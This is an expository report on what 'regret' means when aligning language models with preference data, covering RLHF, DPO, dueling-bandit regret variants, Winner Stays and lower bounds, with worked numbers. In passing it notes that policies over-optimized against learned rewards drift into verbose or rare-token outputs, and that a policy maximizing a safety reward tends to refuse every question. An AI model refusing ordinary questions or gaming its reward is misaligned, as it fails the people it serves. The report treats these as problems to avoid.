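# Which regret to minimize when aligning a language model with preference data

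## Learning from comparisons: the basic terms and a three-response example

Aligning a language model with preference data means showing people two responses to the same prompt, asking which is better, and training the model on their answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from judgments of the form "this behaviour is better than that one" instead of from a numerical reward written by an engineer. Hand-written rewards often cause unintended behaviour. For example, the survey mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative points. It is even harder to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. People can usually pick the better of two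 answers, though, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that annotators find this easier than giving an absolute score.

Collecting comparisons takes time and money, so theorists want algorithms with low regret, which is roughly how far an algorithm falls short of the best available choice while it learns. But papers use "regret" for several different quantities, and two of them can rank the same pair of algorithms in opposite orders. Telling these quantities apart takes some background on how the data comes in and what the training maximizes.

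### One round of data collection

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, typically because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. This starting model is the reference policy. A policy, in this literature, is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. From there an online run repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a prompt from a pool of prompts.
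2. Generate two responses to it, at least one of them from the current policy.
3. Show both to a person, who marks the better one.
4. Refit on all the labels so far, update the policy, and go back to step 1.

Step 2 varies between papers. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which both responses come from the current policy. Wu and colleagues take the second response from the reference policy in every round. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also allows a separate policy used only to generate informative opponents. The policy that supplies the second response is called the sampler.

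In practice, comparisons arrive in batches. According to Xiong and colleagues, teams at Anthropic and Meta retrained their models about once a week, after crowdworkers had talked to the newest model and produced a new batch of comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons and never collects more. Chen and colleagues object that the quality of the responses in that set limits the quality of the result.

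The update in step 4 has two common forms. The older one trains a separate reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. For each labelled pair, training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred response is one point ahead and rises to 1.31 when it is one point behind, so labels that contradict the current scores pull hardest. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses.

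The other form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. This works because, under the penalized objective described below, a policy's probabilities determine the reward differences for which that policy is optimal, so the language model also serves as its own reward model.

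### What a label can reveal

Both forms usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73.1%, and a gap of 2 gives 88.1%.

The last expression depends on the rewards only through their difference. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every win probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot distinguish three excellent responses from three awful ones with the same gaps between them. Rafailov and colleagues show that even a constant that differs from prompt to prompt leaves both the win probabilities and the optimal policy under the penalized objective unchanged. The missing constant is therefore not needed to choose a policy, or to compute regret in units of reward, which is itself a difference.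 Comparisons can reveal the size of a gap, however, because doubling all the rewards raises a 73.1% win rate to 88.1%.

Bradley-Terry is a quite restrictive model of people's preferences. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time, the model implies that A beats C exactly 88.1% of the time, because the odds multiply (2.72 times 2.72 is about 7.39 to 1). It also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

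Theorists can assume less by working with general preferences, where each pair of responses has its own win probability that need not come from a reward. The only requirement is that A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A add up to one. Bradley-Terry is a special case, as Wu and colleagues note.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

One might expect training to maximize expected reward and stop there. In practice the objective for a policy π has a second term:

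J(π) = expected reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over responses y of π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and with many prompts both terms are averages over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is zero if the two are identical, and ln 100, about 4.6, if the new policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. The KL penalty weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence. At β = 1, the policy in this example needs a reward 4.6 above the reference policy's average to match the reference policy on the full objective.

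Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026. The main reason is distrust of the learned reward. Early comparisons come from the reference policy or something close to it, so the reward model is accurate near that policy and unreliable far from it. Lambert writes that under too much optimization, the training reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Some models drifted into verbose, confident answers that were no more helpful, and others repeated rare tokens that happened to score well.

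The other reason for the penalty would hold even with a perfect reward model. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the single highest-reward response, but developers want variety. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety. The policy that maximizes it tends to refuse every question.

The penalty limits over-optimization but does not eliminate it. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned proxy for what people want, and adds that a heavier penalty may also require more training steps.

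Papers use different symbols for the weight on the KL term. Rafailov and colleagues and Chen and colleagues write it as β, Lambert uses both β and λ, and Xiong and colleagues write it as η. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the KL term by 1/η, as do Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. Setting η = 0.1 therefore gives a light penalty in Xiong and colleagues' formulas (β = 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues' notation) and a heavy one in the other two papers (β = 10). Xiong and colleagues also use β, but for the weight on an uncertainty term.

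The mix-up can reverse a conclusion. Wu and colleagues' online guarantee contains the factor exp(η), which is about 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. A reader who mistakes η for the penalty weight will think that strong penalties make the guarantee much weaker, when in fact weak ones do. From here on, β always denotes the penalty weight and replaces 1/η.

### The running example

Take one prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β = 1. Bradley-Terry holds, and these are the true values:

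| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | – | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 26.9% | – | 73.1% |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 11.9% | 26.9% | – |

The learner knows the reference probabilities and sees labels, but never sees the reward column. The reference policy gives the best response least often, so giving it more often raises both the reward and the penalty. Comparisons between two responses drawn from the reference policy are not very informative, because 36% of the pairs are C against C, which provide no information, and only 19% contain A.

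Unlike the example, a real model has an astronomical number of possible responses and must generalize across prompts. The example's reward range also differs from the one in some of the theory. Wu, Wang, Xiong and their colleagues all assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no response can beat another more than 73.1% of the time. Their definitions of regret still apply to the example, but the constants in their guarantees would not. Chen and colleagues allow a wider range because in practice one response often beats another almost every time.

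### Regret, and three questions to ask about it

Regret comes from the theory of bandits, the study of repeated choices whose payoffs the chooser has to learn by choosing. In each round, take the value of the best choice and subtract the value of the choice the algorithm made. Cumulative regret adds these shortfalls over all T rounds of data collection:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds t of (value of the best choice − value of the choice in round t)

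Simple regret is the shortfall of the one policy or response chosen at the end. Nobody can compute simple or cumulative regret during a real run, since the true values are unknown. Theorists instead prove upper bounds, and they look first at how a bound grows with the number of rounds, T. A bound that grows in proportion to T does not rule out that the algorithm never improves. Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order log T for general preferences, where earlier work implied √T. At 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, but these figures leave out the constants, one of which is exp(1/β).

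Versions of regret differ in what they mean by "value", "best" and "choice" in that formula. So when reading a regret bound, it helps to know what the comparison is with, which object the loss belongs to, and what unit the loss is measured in.

The benchmark may be the best single response, which is A in the example, or the policy with the highest expected reward. Xiong and colleagues instead use the best policy for the penalized objective. That policy still gives B and C some of the time, so it has zero regret against itself but positive regret against always answering A. Other definitions measure how much less often the learner's policy beats an opponent than the optimal policy would. The opponent can be a fixed sampler or, when there is no underlying reward, the strongest opponent available.

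Definitions of regret differ in whose loss they count. The classical work on dueling bandits (bandits with comparisons for feedback) counts the loss of the queried pair, because somebody had to look at any poor response in it. Most theory written for language models counts only the loss of the sampling policy behind the first response. Xiong and colleagues say explicitly that this leaves them free to choose the second policy, because its shortfall never enters the sum. Under the loop that Wu and colleagues analyse, 60% of the second responses in the running example would be C in every round, and this would not add to the regret. A definition can also ignore everything that happens during collection and count only the loss of the final policy.

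Regret can also be measured in different units, such as reward, win probability, or reward minus the KL penalty. Regret in reward and regret in win probability can differ sharply because the logistic curve flattens when the reward gap is large. Consider responses with rewards 6 and 5, each facing an opponent with reward 0. They win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, a difference of under half a percentage point, though the better one would beat the other 73.1% of the time head to head. When the opponent is weak, a small regret in win probability can therefore correspond to a large regret in reward, and Chen and colleagues build their argument on this effect.

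The disagreement over whether to count the penalty is more about purpose than mathematics. Chen and colleagues train with the penalty but score the result in plain reward, treating the penalty as a training tool. Wu, Wang, Xiong and their respective colleagues all keep it in the score, as if staying near the reference policy were part of the goal. Chen and colleagues' choice seems more natural if the penalty is there only because the reward model is unreliable, but someone who values the reference policy's variety for its own sake has reason to keep the penalty in the score.

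## Deciding whose loss counts: people who see the queries or users of the final model

Cumulative regret is the natural measure when a bad response shown during data collection can hurt the person who sees it. When the only cost is paying for the label, the natural measure is simple regret, which counts only the shortfall of the final choice.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of trial. A trial for a severe disease enrols people who are already ill, so every wrong treatment harms a patient. A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream and then sells one. Testing a poor formula costs about as much as testing a good one, so only the regret of the product on sale matters. The three researchers became interested in simple regret through programs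 that play Go by simulating many continuations before each move. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, and only the move finally played affects the game.

### Four places where queries appear

A search company can compare two ranking algorithms by interleaving their results on one page and checking which algorithm supplied the first result the user chose. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) uses this case to motivate strong regret, which is zero for a round only if both algorithms compared are the best one. The user wants good results in every position, and each result from a worse algorithm takes a place that a better result could have filled.

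A food-delivery app lists several restaurants and infers preferences from what people pick. Chen and Frazier argue that the user loses something only if her favourite is missing from the list. This motivates weak regret, which is zero in any round where either option is the best one. They make the same argument about broadcaster recommendations on Twitch.

Learning incurs much less weak regret than strong regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) describes how the learner can keep its current favourite in one slot and test challengers in the other. Once the best restaurant occupies the first slot, the app can keep testing others without adding any weak regret. Chen and Frazier prove that the total expected weak regret of their algorithm, Winner Stays, remains below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. Under strong regret, the worst-case total must grow at least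 in proportion to log T for any algorithm, because every test of a challenger adds regret.

**Paid annotators or an AI judge.** Annotators do not rely on the answers they read, so a bad response rarely harms them, though some are distressing to read. The fee is the same for good and bad responses. An AI judge, a model that picks the better response in place of a person, uses only computing time. This is the cosmetics case, so the quality of the final model and the number of labels used are what matter. Wang and Ding cover this under best-arm identification, where the algorithm stops once it is confident enough of the best option and is scored by the number of comparisons it used.

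Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, applies similar reasoning to offline training. The learner takes no actions while someone else collects the data, so Kang scores only the response that the finished reward model ranks first. Kang scores online runs the same way and sums the results over rounds. This total is also called cumulative regret, although it leaves out the responses shown to annotators.

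Suppose a chat product sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user had a real question and may act on one of the answers, so this case is closer to the medical trial. If users always recognized the better answer, weak regret would fit, as it does for restaurants. But in the running example, a user shown A and B picks B 27% of the time. If she relies on the answer she picked, her expected loss is 0.27, whereas weak regret for that query is 0 and average regret, the mean shortfall of the two responses, is 0.5.

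Even the figure of 0.27 depends on counting a vote for B as a mistake. B may be better for some people, in which case they lose nothing, and the problem is that the model assigns one reward to everybody.

### The same 1,000 queries under different plans

Suppose a developer has 1,000 queries to compare responses A, B and C, which have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and then releases a single response. For simplicity, we leave out the KL penalty. The average regret of a query is 0.5 for A against B, 1 for A against C, and 1.5 for B against C.

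A hasty developer queries A against B once and then queries the winner against itself 999 times. The first query costs 0.5. If A wins, the rest are free. If B wins, which happens 26.9% of the time, each of the remaining queries costs 1. The expected total is

0.5 + 0.269 × 999 ≈ 269

and 27% of the time the developer releases B. (The plan is also lucky, because it never looks at C, and C happens to be the worst.)

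A thorough developer spreads the queries evenly over the three pairs, for a total of

333.3 × (0.5 + 1 + 1.5) = 1,000

With about 333 comparisons per pair, the chance that B beats A more often than it loses to A is below one in a quadrillion, so this developer almost surely releases A.

The hasty plan looks almost four times better if only the annotators' queries count, but the thorough plan is much better if only the release counts. Its expected shortfall is then practically zero, compared with 0.27 for the hasty plan. If both count, the thorough plan loses an extra 731 during collection and saves 0.27 each time somebody uses the released response. It comes out ahead after about 2,700 uses, which is very few for a popular product.

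Neither plan is sensible, though. A developer could query each pair a moderate number of times, find the response that won most of its comparisons with each of the others, and then query that response against itself until the 1,000 queries run out:

| Plan | Expected average regret over 1,000 queries | Chance that the final choice is not A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B once, then repeat the winner | 269 | 27% |
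| 21 queries per pair, then repeat the winner | 74 | 1.1% |
| 51 queries per pair, then repeat the winner | 153 | 0.02% |
| All queries spread evenly | 1,000 | practically 0 |

Both middle plans beat the hasty one on both measures, so the measures conflict much less than they seemed to in the first comparison. They still conflict, because going from 51 queries per pair to 21 halves the cumulative regret but makes a wrong release about fifty times as likely.

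The middle plans also benefit from the large gap between A and B. If B's reward were 1.9, 21 queries would identify A only slightly more reliably than a coin toss. The developer cannot know the gap in advance. A developer using paid annotators would also skip the uninformative repeats at the end, and either stop early or spend the money on other prompts.

Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, model both the loss to people during the experiment and the loss to the wider population after the experimenter picks a treatment for everyone. They find that familiar algorithms can serve a broad class of such objectives if the experimenter adjusts one number, and that much shorter experiments often add little to either loss. The table is at least consistent with the second finding, because 153 queries do almost as well as 1,000.

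### Why low cumulative regret limits the final choice

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. In their setting a learner picks one of K options (called arms) in each round, sees a reward, and recommends one arm after n rounds. Suppose the learner comes with a guarantee that, on every problem where rewards are 0 or 1, its expected cumulative regret is at most C · ε(n). The constant C may depend on the problem, but the function ε may not. Now take any three or more such arms whose success probabilities are all different and all below 1. Then the arms can be put in some order for which

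expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · exp(−D · ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller ε is, the higher this floor. A later survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), shortens the result to "simple regret is at least exp(−C × cumulative regret)".

The proof considers the case in which, by bad luck, the best arm returns 0 every time the learner tries it. The learner cannot tell this apart from a problem in which the arm is worthless, where low cumulative regret requires trying the arm only rarely. So the learner soon stops trying it. This happens fairly often, because a short run of failures is not very unlikely.

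Finally, Bubeck and colleagues suppose that the worst arm has also returned only zeros, so the learner has no evidence to tell the best arm from the worst. Averaged over the possible orderings of the arms, it recommends the best one at most half the time, which gives the factor of one half.

The theorem's conditions follow from this argument. It excludes success probabilities of 1 because an arm that always succeeds could never have a losing streak. It requires a third arm because the learner needs a better option than trying the two unlucky ones. The lower bound holds for at least one ordering of the arms, but not necessarily all, because a learner that always recommends the first arm will sometimes be right by accident.

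No algorithm can make cumulative regret grow more slowly than ln n, and an algorithm that achieves this rate can shrink simple regret no faster than a power of n. Trying every arm equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. For an arm that succeeds half the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million, and the chance of 333 in a row is about 1 in 10^100.

Bubeck and colleagues say their theorem should be read as a result about very large numbers of rounds, so it does not imply that a developer should sample everything equally. In their simulations with 20 arms and a moderate number of rounds, an algorithm designed for cumulative regret, which tries the arm with the highest plausible value, had lower simple regret than equal sampling. Equal sampling spends most of its rounds on arms that are clearly bad. A language model has far more than 20 possible responses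 to a prompt, so an alignment run probably never has enough rounds for equal sampling to do better.

The theorem is also about learners that try one arm at a time. Wang and Ding argue that the conflict is weaker when the learner chooses two, since one arm can be used to explore and the other to exploit. Their method identifies the best arm while keeping weak regret low, and both the number of comparisons needed and the weak regret grow only in proportion to the number of arms. They assume that one arm beats every other more than half the time and that no pair is exactly even. The method's strong regret still grows with log T.

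### When the best response depends on the prompt

The running example has only one prompt. With many prompts, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (here, the prompt) before choosing. *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) studies both kinds of regret in this setting.

The algorithm has a setting ω, which can be anything from 1 to the number of arms K. At ω = 1, its cumulative regret is close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems. Raising ω helps the final policy on easier problems, where the best arm is clearly ahead in every context and the learner's class of reward models contains the true one. With enough data, the final policy's simple regret on these problems falls to about 1/√ω of its worst-case rate, but the guarantee for cumulative regret gets worse by a factor of about √ω. With 16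 arms and ω = 16, ignoring constants and logarithms, the final policy has a quarter of the regret, while the bound on regret during collection is four times as large.

For each context, the algorithm keeps a set of arms that might be best and draws one from it at random. A wide set is less likely to leave out the best arm, so the learner gets the data it needs to evaluate the optimal policy. But a wide set also exposes people to more bad arms.

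Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. They construct problems in which the best arm leads by 0.24 in every context, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Any algorithm that achieves the improved simple regret on all of these problems must have about √ω times the usual cumulative regret on at least one of them.

They contrast this with bandits without contexts, where successively eliminating bad arms beats the worst-case rates for both kinds of regret. This is compatible with the conflict that Bubeck and colleagues found without contexts, because an algorithm can beat the worst-case rates on both measures without being the best possible on both. For instance, the plan with 51 queries per pair does well on both measures but cannot match the even spread on the final choice.

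This setting includes prompts, so it matches language models better than a fixed set of arms does, although the learner still sees numerical rewards rather than comparisons. So it seems likely that a developer who shows experimental answers to live users faces a real conflict between those users and later ones, but the size of the √ω factor shouldn't be taken literally.

### Reasons to care about cumulative regret with paid annotators

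If nobody is hurt by a bad query, it would be natural to ignore cumulative regret altogether. There are still some reasons not to.

Keeping cumulative regret low can also help users of the final model. One reason is that a run may end early, because the money runs out or something goes wrong. Bubeck and colleagues therefore require the learner to have a recommendation ready after every round. Suppose a run is equally likely to stop at any round, and the developer then releases the policy that was generating the queries. The expected shortfall of the release is the cumulative regret divided by the number of planned rounds, so lowering cumulative regret lowers the expected shortfall.

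Early stopping is a weaker reason to minimize cumulative regret if the developer can release a policy other than the one that generates the queries. In the example, someone who stops the even spread after 63 queries has 21 labels for each pair and would choose A 98.9% of the time, the same as in the plan with 21 queries per pair. The poor responses shown before stopping do not make that choice worse. Early stopping therefore supports low cumulative regret mainly when the same policy collects the data and is released to users, which is often the case in alignment runs. If developers ship intermediate models from weekly retraining, the shortfalls of those models also reach users.

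Low cumulative regret can also be a sign of useful data. A policy that already gives good responses gathers labels that separate good responses from slightly better ones, and the final model needs those distinctions. The 20-arm simulations partly support this, though a policy that settles too early on one kind of response would learn little about the alternatives.

A small cumulative regret does not guarantee that the last policy is good. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) make this point about learning from comparisons in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and they report the shortfall of the output policy separately. Both versions of their algorithm draw a random guess at the reward in each round and train a policy for that guess. The guesses vary most where the comparisons so far have revealed least. In the version for cumulative regret, the guesses are centred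 on the current estimate of the reward, so the policies tend to be good. In the version for pure exploration, they are centred on zero, so the learner ignores its current estimate and tries whatever it is unsure about. This is reasonable when only paid annotators read the responses.

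## Scoring a queried pair: average, strong and weak regret

A query involves two responses, so a developer who wants to count losses during data collection has to combine two shortfalls into one number. Let r* be the reward of the best response, and r₁ and r₂ the rewards of the two queried responses. Then

average regret = r* − (r₁ + r₂)/2

strong regret = r* − min(r₁, r₂)

weak regret = r* − max(r₁, r₂)

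Average regret is the mean of the two shortfalls, strong regret is the larger one, and weak regret is the smaller one. If the query is B against C in the running example, the shortfalls are 1 and 2, so the average, strong and weak regrets are 1.5, 2 and 1. With many prompts, r* is the reward of the best response to the current prompt, as in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which trains neural networks on human comparisons.

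Theorists often use a binary form of regret that ignores the size of the shortfall. In Chen and Frazier's version, strong regret is 1 unless both responses are the best one, and weak regret is 1 unless at least one of them is. The sum of binary regret over a run is the number of bad rounds. Average regret doesn't need a separate binary form because it would be the same as strong regret's, since the mean of two shortfalls is zero exactly when the larger one is zero. Multiplying a bound on bad rounds by the largest possible shortfall, which is 2 in the example, gives a bound in reward.

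Shortfall can also be defined by win probability, which works even if no reward underlies the preferences. A response's shortfall is then the probability that the best response beats it, minus one half. This is 0.231 for B and 0.381 for C. So C is twice as bad as B in reward, about 1.6 times as bad in win probability, and equally bad in the binary form.

### Several meanings of "strong regret"

The name "strong regret" is less settled than the formulas. Yue and Joachims (2009) introduced the dueling bandit problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* because they wanted search engines to learn from clicks. They scored each comparison by the sum of the two shortfalls in win probability and called this simply "regret". At about the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the case with a finite list of options in *The K-armed Dueling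 Bandits Problem*. They kept the sum, named it strong regret, and introduced weak regret for the smaller shortfall.

They also suggested reading strong regret as the fraction of users who would prefer the best option to one drawn at random from the queried pair. That reading fits the mean of the two shortfalls better than their sum. When the query is B against C, 73.1% of users prefer A to B and 88.1% prefer A to C. The average is 80.6%, or 30.6 points above an even split. That is the mean shortfall, and the sum is 61.2 points.

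Many later writers took the mean and kept the name. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, describes strong regret as averaging the quality of the two options. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, write "average or strong regret" as if the two were synonyms. But Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, treat the mean as the ordinary regret and use "strong" for the larger shortfall. Hüllermeier is an author of both the survey and the 2022 paper, so even one person's usage varies. (A journal published the survey in 2021 under the same title, with Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021) as authors.)

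A single query of B against C therefore gets quite different scores:

| Source | Name of the loss | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | regret | sum of the shortfalls in win probability | 0.61 |
| Yue and colleagues | strong regret | sum of the shortfalls in win probability | 0.61 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | strong regret | larger shortfall in win probability | 0.38 |
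| Kolpaczki and colleagues | average or strong regret | mean shortfall in win probability | 0.31 |
| Chen and Frazier, binary form | strong regret | 1 unless both responses are the best one | 1 |
| Chen and Frazier, reward form | strong regret | mean shortfall in reward | 1.5 |

The clash mostly doesn't affect growth rates. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the larger one is at least the mean and at most twice the mean. If either the mean or the larger shortfall grows like log T, so does the other. But a reader who compares the constants in two papers' bounds without checking the formula can easily be off by a factor of two. Weak regret, by contrast, can be zero while the other two are large. From here on, "average" means the mean shortfall and "strong" the larger one.

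### What each pair costs and what its label is worth

Fisher information is the usual measure of how much a label on a pair reveals about the gap between the two rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, a label on a pair with win probability p has Fisher information p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the label, as Oh, Park and Paik (2025) point out in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. After n labels on a pair, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

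| Query | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret | Information in one label about the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| A against B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.197 |
| A against C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.105 |
| B against B | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B against C | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.197 |
| C against C | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |

The formula p(1 − p) would give 0.25, its highest possible value, for a response paired with itself. But the reward gap in that pair is zero whatever the rewards are, so the label is random and gives no information about them.

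The only query with zero average and strong regret is A against A, and the learner gets no information from it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a learner that keeps making this query as abstaining from further information. Every useful query therefore adds average and strong regret, so a good algorithm under either measure has to limit how many it makes. Under weak regret, A against B and A against C both have zero regret and are informative. The only difficulty is that the learner doesn't know at the start that A is the response to keep in the pair.

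Among the informative queries, A against B gives the most information per unit of loss under average regret. It provides 0.197 units of information for a loss of 0.5, whereas B against C provides the same amount, about a different gap, for a loss of 1.5. Under strong regret, including the best response doesn't reduce the loss, so A against C and B against C both have a loss of 2.

Ruling out C takes fewer labels than ruling out B, even though each label gives less information about C's exact reward. With 100 labels, the typical error is about 0.23 for the gap between A and B and about 0.31 for the gap between A and C. But the A–C gap is twice as large, so it is about 6.5 typical errors from zero, compared with 4.4 for the A–B gap.

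Yue and colleagues point out that an algorithm can waste many comparisons on two nearly tied responses that are both worse than the best one, which average and strong regret penalize heavily. Suppose C's reward were 0.99 instead of 0, nearly tied with B and well below A. Telling B from C with a margin of two typical errors would take about 160,000 labels, each with an average regret of about 1, and the answer would be useless because A is better than both. Tournaments designed to find the best option with few comparisons can keep repeating matches like this. To keep regret low, an algorithm has to drop both responses once it is clear that they lose to A, without settling which is worse.

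### Winner Stays

Chen and Frazier's algorithm Winner Stays, whose total weak regret has a fixed limit, needs only one number per response, which is the number of comparisons it has won minus the number it has lost. At the start, every count is zero. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Query the response with the highest count against the response with the next highest count. In a tie, prefer a response from the previous query.
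2. Add one to the winner's count and subtract one from the loser's.

Suppose the first query compares B with C and B wins. The counts are now 1 for B, 0 for A and −1 for C, so the next query compares B with A. If B wins again, it has 2 and the others have −1 each. If A wins, A leads by 1 to 0, and the two are compared until one of them reaches 2. Either way, the winner ends with a count of 2 and the other two with −1. Chen and Frazier call this sequence a round, but this report calls it a cycle because "round" already means a single query here.

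The next cycle begins with the survivor as the incumbent and another response as the challenger. The incumbent starts at 2 and the challenger at −1, and their match ends when one of them reaches 3. So the incumbent needs one more win than losses, while the challenger needs four more wins than losses. In the third cycle the challenger needs seven. A response therefore becomes harder to displace with each cycle it wins.

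This is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with favourable odds becomes less likely to go broke as their money grows. If A is the incumbent and B the challenger, the chance that A loses its lead is 9% in the second match of the first cycle, 1.2% in the first match of the second cycle, and 0.06% in the first match of the third.

A bad incumbent lacks this protection. If B leads and A challenges, B again needs only one net win, but on average each query moves the score in A's favor. If p is the smallest probability that the better response wins in any pair (0.731 in the example), Chen and Frazier show that the better response takes the lead with probability at least (2p − 1)/p, or 63% here, however far behind it starts.

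Weak regret builds up only in matches that don't involve A. Such a match can last longer in later cycles, because a challenger has further to climb, and its expected length grows roughly in proportion to the number of cycles. Meanwhile the chance that A is not leading falls by a factor of at least (1 − p)/p, or 0.37, per cycle. The second effect wins, since a quantity that grows steadily, multiplied by one that shrinks exponentially, has a finite sum. With N responses, Chen and Frazier prove that

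expected number of bad rounds ≤ N/(2p − 1)² + pN²/(2p − 1)³

where a bad round is a query that leaves out the best response. For the running example this is 14 + 67, or about 81 bad rounds, whether the run has a thousand queries or a million. Each bad round has to be B against C, which costs a weak regret of 1, so the limit in reward units is also 81.

The bound is very loose. The average number of bad rounds in the example, computed directly from its probabilities, is a little over one, and a third of that comes from the first query, which leaves out A one time in three. Chen and Frazier also prove a bound that grows like N log N instead of N² when the responses have a consistent order, as they do under Bradley-Terry. But its constant is much larger, so it gives 519 for the example, and with this p it is the smaller of the two bounds only when there are at least 55 responses.

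A more serious weakness is that p covers every pair, including those without the winner, A. If C's reward were 0.99, so that B and C nearly tied, the bound would rise from 81 to about 36 million, although finding A would be hardly any harder. The algorithm would do much better than this bound, because even an evenly balanced match ends fairly quickly. It lasts seven queries on average when the challenger needs seven net wins and the incumbent needs one.

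Kolpaczki and colleagues avoid this dependence with an algorithm called Beat the Winner Reset. The incumbent and a challenger play until one has a set number of wins. The loser joins the back of a queue, and the required number rises with each match that the incumbent survives. The bound is 20N · ln N/Δ² bad rounds, where Δ is the smallest amount by which the best response's win probability exceeds one half. Δ depends only on comparisons with the best response, so a near-tie between B and C doesn't affect the bound. In the running example the bound is about 1,235, worse than Winner Stays' 81, but it would stay the same if C's reward rose to 0.99. The algorithm requires Δ to set the number of wins (here 13, then 18, then 21), whereas Winner Stays for weak regret has no settings.

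According to Wang and Ding, a 2024 lower bound implies that weak regret must be at least of order N/Δ when the best response leads by a wide margin, so some dependence on N and the gap Δ is unavoidable.

Chen and Frazier's simulations support the theory. With 50 options, where the better of any two won 80% of the time, Winner Stays found the best after about 500 comparisons and then stopped accumulating weak regret. It needed a similar number when recommending 100 Las Vegas restaurants, using preferences inferred from the Yelp reviews of 49 users. Relative Upper Confidence Bound, a standard algorithm, was still accumulating weak regret almost linearly in the 50-option test. The comparison slightly favors Winner Stays, because the other algorithm was designed to minimize strong regret.

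All of this assumes that one response beats every other and that preferences never change. When preferences are cyclic, there may be no such response, and regret needs other definitions. If preferences change abruptly at unknown times, the bound for Beat the Winner Reset grows with log T, because the algorithm needs time to detect that the response it favours now loses. Hilgendorf lets an adversary choose the preferences in each round and proves a weak-regret bound of order √(NT log N).

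### Why strong regret keeps growing

The logarithmic lower bound on strong regret comes from Yue and colleagues, who prove that in the worst case the total grows at least in proportion to

(N/ε) · log T

where ε is the amount by which the best response's chance of beating its closest rival exceeds one half.

In one world A is the best response, and in a second C is the best and nothing else has changed. An algorithm with low regret in both has to query C rarely in the first world and almost all the time in the second. It therefore has to distinguish the two worlds, and only comparisons involving C provide evidence for this, at most about 16ε² each. A mistake could add regret in all T rounds, so the algorithm must keep the chance of one near 1/T, which requires evidence of order log T. C therefore has to appear in about log T/ε² comparisons. Each adds at least ε to the regret, which comes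 to log T/ε for C, and the same holds for every other losing response.

Weak regret escapes this argument because all those comparisons can be between C and A, which cost nothing.

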